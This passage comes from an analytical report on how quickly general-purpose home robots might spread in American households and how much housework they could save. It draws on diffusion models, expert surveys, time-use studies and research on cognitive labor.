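| 30% ceiling | 2% | 11% | 23% |
| 90% ceiling | 2% | 14% | 47% |
| 1% in 2032 | 4% | 19% | 45% |
| 1% in 2044 | under 1% | 3% | 15% |
| Fastest: microwave's speed, 90% ceiling, 1% in 2032 | 16% | 80% | 90% |
| Slowest: vacuum cleaner's speed, 30% ceiling, 1% in 2044 | under 1% | 2% | 4% |

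The speed of adoption affects ownership in 2050 the most, followed by the starting date. The ceiling on ownership hardly matters until later. Raising it from 30 to 90 percent adds only about three percentage points in 2050, because most of the growth comes after that.

The logistic curve probably makes early adoption too slow. Tobey's estimates suggest that the refrigerator went from 1 to 10 percent of American homes in five or six years, while a logistic curve fitted to its later growth takes 13. If robots followed the refrigerator's actual path, scaled down to a 60 percent ceiling, they would be in about 7 percent of homes in 2040, 28 percent in 2050 and 44 percent in 2060.

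Manufacturers could probably keep up with the middle scenario once the industry was established. Ownership would grow by at most 2.8 percentage points a year in that scenario, or about 3.5 million robots sold to new American owners. Replacement sales would eventually be larger. If 60 percent of homes had a robot and each robot lasted five years, Americans would need 15 million replacements a year. Companies shipped about 24 million robot vacuums worldwide in 2025, but a robot vacuum has far fewer parts than a home robot would.

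### Products that never got there

Every product in the table of dates reached at least half of American homes. A forecast based only on these products therefore assumes that home robots will succeed.

*Appliances in U.S. Households* also includes some appliances that did not keep spreading. Waterbed heaters were in 14 percent of homes in 1987, the same share as microwaves in 1980. Microwaves were in 79 percent of homes by 1990, while waterbed heaters had fallen to 8 percent by 1997. Waterbed heaters had passed take-off long before 1987 by the usual measure, since products are in 1.7 percent of homes on average at that point. Portable kerosene heaters peaked at about 6 percent, and separate freezers fell from 38 percent in 1980 to 32 percent in 2001.

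Companies fail even more often than products. *Strategic Dynamic Models*, a summary of marketing research, describes a 1993 study by Golder and Tellis in which nearly half of market pioneers had failed. Earlier studies had looked mostly at companies that survived. The lasting leaders entered on average about 13 years after the first pioneers, so the company that eventually sells the most home robots may not have started yet.

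Early sales won't quickly show how many homes will eventually have robots. Suppose robots are in 1 percent of homes in one year and 2 percent four years later. Logistic curves with ceilings of 10 percent and 100 percent both fit these figures perfectly. After another four years, the first curve predicts 3.6 percent and the second 4.0 percent, a difference too small for most surveys to detect. Even 12 years after the first measurement, the predictions are only 5.6 and 7.7 percent. A forecaster would do better to find out whether the first owners still use their robots, since many people who received a free robot vacuum soon stopped using it.

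### How robots differ from the older appliances

Robots won't have to wait for homes to get electricity, as the early appliances did, but this advantage may not last once sales are under way. Van den Bulte found that products needing large investments in infrastructure, such as radio, television and cellular phones, spread faster than others after reaching 5 percent of homes.

Software updates could also speed up adoption. In the model used by Greenwood and colleagues, a household that expects prices to fall must decide whether to buy an appliance now or wait. Households face the same choice if they expect robots to do more chores soon. Updates weaken the case for waiting, because a robot bought today can learn to fold shirts next year. But updates can't give it better hands, so buyers who expect rapid progress in hardware have a good reason to wait.

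Renting could make the biggest difference early on, because one robot can serve many homes. If each robot made 20 visits a week, about 63,000 robots could visit 1 percent of American homes every week. That is about as many humanoids as companies have shipped so far. Tau sends two robots to each weekly customer, which would double the number needed, but that is still only a tenth of the number needed for 1 percent of homes to own one. Robot services could therefore reach 1 percent of homes years before 2035, if they can bring down the cost of remote pilots. Neighbors in an apartment building could also share a robot.

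The other main differences favor slower adoption. A refrigerator works well in almost any kitchen, while a robot has to handle each family's stairs, clutter and pets. The robot's price and upkeep are also obstacles. Families may also refuse a robot for reasons that never applied to a dishwasher, such as privacy or their children's safety. Better software may remove some of these objections, but a lower price probably won't.

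## How much housework home robots could remove

For an average American couple, a general-purpose robot could cut core housework from 17 hours a week to about 7, or leave it almost unchanged. The result depends mainly on how much the robot can do in the kitchen and how much attention it needs. Even a robot that did all the cooking, cleaning and laundry would remove less than half of the couple's home production, because shopping, planning and looking after people would remain.

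### What experts expected

*The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan to estimate the percentage by which technology could cut the time people now spend on each of 17 household tasks within five and ten years. The survey ran from September 2020 to June 2021 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. All but eight experts changed at least one estimate.

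| Task | Time saved within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Dishwashing | 33% | 47% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 27% | 39% |

The most pessimistic experts expected technology to save an average of 9 percent of the time within ten years, and the most optimistic expected 72 percent. British experts averaged 42 percent and Japanese experts 36 percent. British men gave the highest estimates and Japanese men the lowest. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in such jobs do little housework themselves and so see little demand for expensive machines, but the sample is too small and unrepresentative to confirm this. Experts in corporate laboratories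 and startups were more cautious, at 35 percent, than academics or businesspeople.

In these forecasts, the experts could count any use of AI, not only robots, so much of the saving in shopping would probably come from software. The survey left out any new work the technology might create.

The five-year estimates reached their target dates between September 2025 and June 2026. In February 2026, Epoch AI rated laundry folding and bedroom tidying as "validated in lab", two stages short of full commercial use. It rated kitchen cleaning one stage earlier and put cooking at the earliest stage of research. As a forecast for robots, saving a third of cooking time within five years was much too optimistic. The estimate for cleaning is harder to judge because robot vacuums count toward it.

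Experts have not always been too optimistic. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 16 machine-learning researchers gave a median 55 percent chance that AI would be able to fold laundry within ten years. The forecast looks reasonable because robots can already fold many kinds of clothes, though slowly.

In more recent forecasts, robots also take on housework well before care. As of October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for a reliable general household robot was August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) gives July 2041 for a robot that can safely change a diaper. Only 53 people contributed to the first forecast and 18 to the second.

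In *The future of unpaid work*, Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues (2023) used a different method and reached a higher figure, estimating that automation could save 50 to 60 percent of unpaid work time in Britain and Japan. They matched each household task to similar paid jobs, such as cooking to the work of cooks and bakers, and used existing estimates of how easily machines could do those jobs. They describe their results as an upper bound on the number of people who could take paid jobs, partly because a business can spread the cost of a machine over far more work than a household can. Two of the three sets of estimates they used also measure the chance that a machine could do a whole job, rather than the share of time it would save.

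The public may be even more optimistic. In a survey of 1,333 young people in China, 72.5 percent expected robots to do most housework in the future, according to China Youth Daily's *未来家务大都靠机器人* (2026). The question did not specify a date, and nearly three-quarters of respondents lived in large cities.

### Which chores people want robots to do

A robot saves time only on the chores its owner gives it. In *Why Automate This?*, Ray, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three American datasets to find out what makes people want to hand over a chore. In the first, 1,949 people recruited online rated how much they wanted a robot to do various tasks. The other two recorded how long people spent on different activities and how they felt during them.

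People's wish to automate an activity had almost no relationship with how long it took (a correlation of 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1). They were keener to automate activities that made them less happy (−0.36), and they also tended to want robots for activities that caused more pain.

Cooking takes more time than any other household activity in the study, but it ranked last of 20 for how much people wanted it automated. Cleaning the kitchen afterwards ranked high. Owners might therefore keep cooking even if a robot could do it, which would rule out one of the largest possible time savings.

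Women most wanted to automate activities they found stressful, while men's preferences were more closely tied to how unhappy an activity made them. Men gave higher priority than women did to automating laundry and sewing, which they spend less time on. Women gave higher priority to automating repairs and lawn care.

The result for time is clearer than the results for feelings. Ray and colleagues calculated 42 correlations across the whole sample and its subgroups. Six were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance. The three datasets cover different people, so they can't show that someone who hates ironing wants a robot to do it. The survey also didn't mention a price, and seeing one might make people think harder about the hours they would save.

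### A worked estimate for one household

The household here combines the 2025 averages for an American man and an American woman. It does about 38 hours of home production a week, not counting gardening, repairs and some smaller tasks. A couple with young children would do much more.

Core housework after the robot arrives is:

Hours = Σ *h*ᵢ(1 + *g*ᵢ)(1 − *s*ᵢ) + *R*

Here *h*ᵢ is the time the couple now spends on chore *i*, *g*ᵢ is how much more of the chore they want done, and *s*ᵢ is the share of the work the robot does. *R* is the time they spend supervising the robot, tidying up for it and maintaining it.

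We assume that in the favorable case, the robot does 60 percent of the kitchen work and 80 percent of the cleaning and laundry. In the unfavorable case, we assume it does 10 percent of the kitchen work and half of the cleaning and laundry. In both cases, we also assume that the couple wants 50 percent more cleaning and laundry.

| Hours a week for the couple | Now | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
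|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and kitchen cleanup | 10.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Cleaning | 4.6 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Laundry | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Extra cleaning and laundry | – | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Supervising the robot | – | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Tidying up for the robot | – | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Maintaining the robot | – | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| *Core housework, including robot care* | *16.9* | *7.1* | *16.7* |
| Shopping and household management | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
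| Looking after people | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| *All home production* | *37.8* | *28.0* | *37.6* |

In the favorable case, core housework falls by 58 percent, but all home production falls by only 26 percent. In the unfavorable case, the couple saves a net of about 12 minutes a week. The robot still does a lot of work, but the couple spends most of the time it frees up looking after it and doing extra cleaning and laundry.

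Kitchen work makes the biggest difference to the time saved. If the robot in the favorable case did no kitchen work, the couple would save 3.8 hours a week instead of 9.8. If it washed up but didn't cook, the savings would fall between those figures. Cooking is also the chore robots are furthest from doing and people least want to give up.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues' ten-year estimates imply that automation would save the same couple nearly 8 hours of core housework, before subtracting any time spent on the machines. It would also save them about 5 hours of shopping, but a robot that stays at home could do little to reduce shopping time.

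### Could a robot replace the person?

The best reason to expect robots to remove more housework than older appliances did is that they could work without an operator. Most appliances, like the wringer washer, needed a person to run them, but an autonomous robot could do every step, so an hour of its work could replace an hour of a person's. That implies a higher elasticity of substitution between machines and human time than Ramey's rough estimate of 0.8 for the twentieth century, perhaps high enough that cheaper machines would reduce the time people spend on housework.

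The rising standards that Cowan and Mokyr describe would also matter less if a robot did nearly all of a chore. They are a serious concern if it does only half, because the household loses the whole saving once it wants twice as much done. If the robot does 80 percent, the household would have to want five times as much done to lose the saving, and at 95 percent, 20 times as much. Few families would want their floors cleaned 20 times as often.

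People's standards could still limit how much housework they are willing to hand over to robots. One woman interviewed by China Youth Daily said that a robot could hardly meet her standards if it did all the housework. She already uses an old-fashioned washing machine because an automatic one doesn't let her interfere with the cycle to soak her clothes overnight.

The elasticity may also be high for some tasks and low for others. In the favorable case, the robot removes so much other work that shopping, management and care rise from 55 to 75 percent of the couple's home production. Improving its cleaning further would then save little more time. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' experts mostly gave social reasons for expecting care to be automated less, such as privacy and the effects on a child's development.

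Servants are the closest precedent for a machine that replaces a person, and they did not necessarily give housewives much free time. Pennsylvania housewives surveyed in 1912–14 reported long hours of housework despite having a lot of help. They might have worked even longer without it, but their example shows that a household can use extra labor to run a more demanding home.

### Planning and noticing

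Someone also has to notice that the detergent is running out or that a child needs a clean uniform on Thursday. In *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor*, Daminger (2019) calls this cognitive labor and treats it as a distinct part of housework. She interviewed the members of 35 couples, 70 people in all, who also logged their decisions over 24 hours. In their accounts she found four activities: anticipating a need, identifying ways to meet it, choosing one, and monitoring the result (Behavioral Scientist, *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters*).

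Women did more of the anticipating and monitoring, while couples shared decisions more equally, according to The Society Pages. Everyone interviewed had a degree and a child under five, so the results may not apply to other households.

A robot that washes clothes when told to would do none of this work. It could even create more, because someone would have to decide what the robot should do and check that it had done so. Time diaries, which record about 2.3 hours a week of household management for the average couple, would miss much of the change because people often plan while doing something else.

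Altman and Humberd (2023) are more hopeful, arguing that AI and self-driving vehicles could relieve the mental burden of running a home, which earlier household technologies did not do. A robot with cameras could notice an empty milk carton, and AI assistants can already track appointments and school emails. So the monitoring that Daminger describes might be easier to automate than cooking.

In *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?*, Cooper (2026) doubts that AI help with household work would free much of women's time, noting that women often took on managing their families' online communications and their children's media use, and that expectations of mothers have risen. Cooper also cites an estimate by the consulting firm PwC that AI help with unpaid household work could be worth $330 billion if 40 percent of people adopted it. That figure includes the value of lower stress,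 so it can't be converted into hours saved.

In *labor and love*, Daminger finds most of the new AI tools for households underwhelming but does not doubt that AI could make home life easier. The benefit depends on whether the software can act on a need before anyone mentions it, and reliably enough that nobody has to check. If a parent still has to confirm that the uniform is clean, the robot has saved them the washing, but they still have to worry about it.

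### Who would gain

Women would save more time than men because they do more of the housework. In the favorable case, the average woman would save about 7.3 hours a week and the average man 3.5, before subtracting each person's share of the hour spent looking after the robot. Hertog and colleagues estimate that automation could save a British woman about 3 hours on a weekday and a British man 1.5. In Japan, they estimate that it could save women 3.5 hours and men just under one.

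Saving more time would not make the division of housework fairer. British women aged 20 to 59 do 1,793 hours of unpaid work a year and men do 947. If automation removed 55 percent of both, the gap would shrink from 846 hours to about 380, but women would still do 65 percent of the remaining work. Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025) raises the possibility that handing planning to AI could also excuse male partners from sharing it.

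Hertog and colleagues estimate that automation could free enough time for up to 5.8 percent of women in Britain and 9.3 percent in Japan to take a full-time or part-time job. Women of the age to have young children would save the most time but would be the least likely to save enough for a job, because childcare would still fill much of their day.

Richer households would probably get robots first. NEO would cost about 33 weeks' pay for someone who earns half the median wage. But many rich households already pay a cleaner, so a robot might save them money instead of time. A poorer family that does all its own housework has more hours to save, and it could perhaps rent a robot by the hour sooner than it could buy one.

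For older and disabled people, the main benefit might be getting chores done that they can't do themselves, rather than saving time. Someone who can't bend down to load a washing machine would gain clean clothes and some independence, even if a time diary showed no saving. Relatives who now do the chores might save hours. Older and disabled people may need different things from a robot than other buyers do, but fewer than 6 percent of those who rated chores in the survey used by Ray and colleagues said they had a disability.

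### Who would take on the shifted work

Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn that automation could reduce demand for domestic and care workers, leaving fewer opportunities for migrants from poorer countries. Cleaners' jobs would be safest in homes where robots work badly, such as those with stairs and clutter. If robot services mostly attract people who have never hired a cleaner, as Tau hopes, early job losses could be small.

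Remote operators would do some of the work, as they already do at Tau, and the amount could be large even if the robot did most things by itself. In the favorable case, the robot does chores that would take a person about 14 hours a week. At a third of a person's speed, it would need about 43 hours. If an operator guided it for a fifth of that time, the operator would work 8.6 hours a week. The couple's core housework would still fall from 16.9 hours to 7.1, but total human work, paid and unpaid, would fall only to 15.6 hours.
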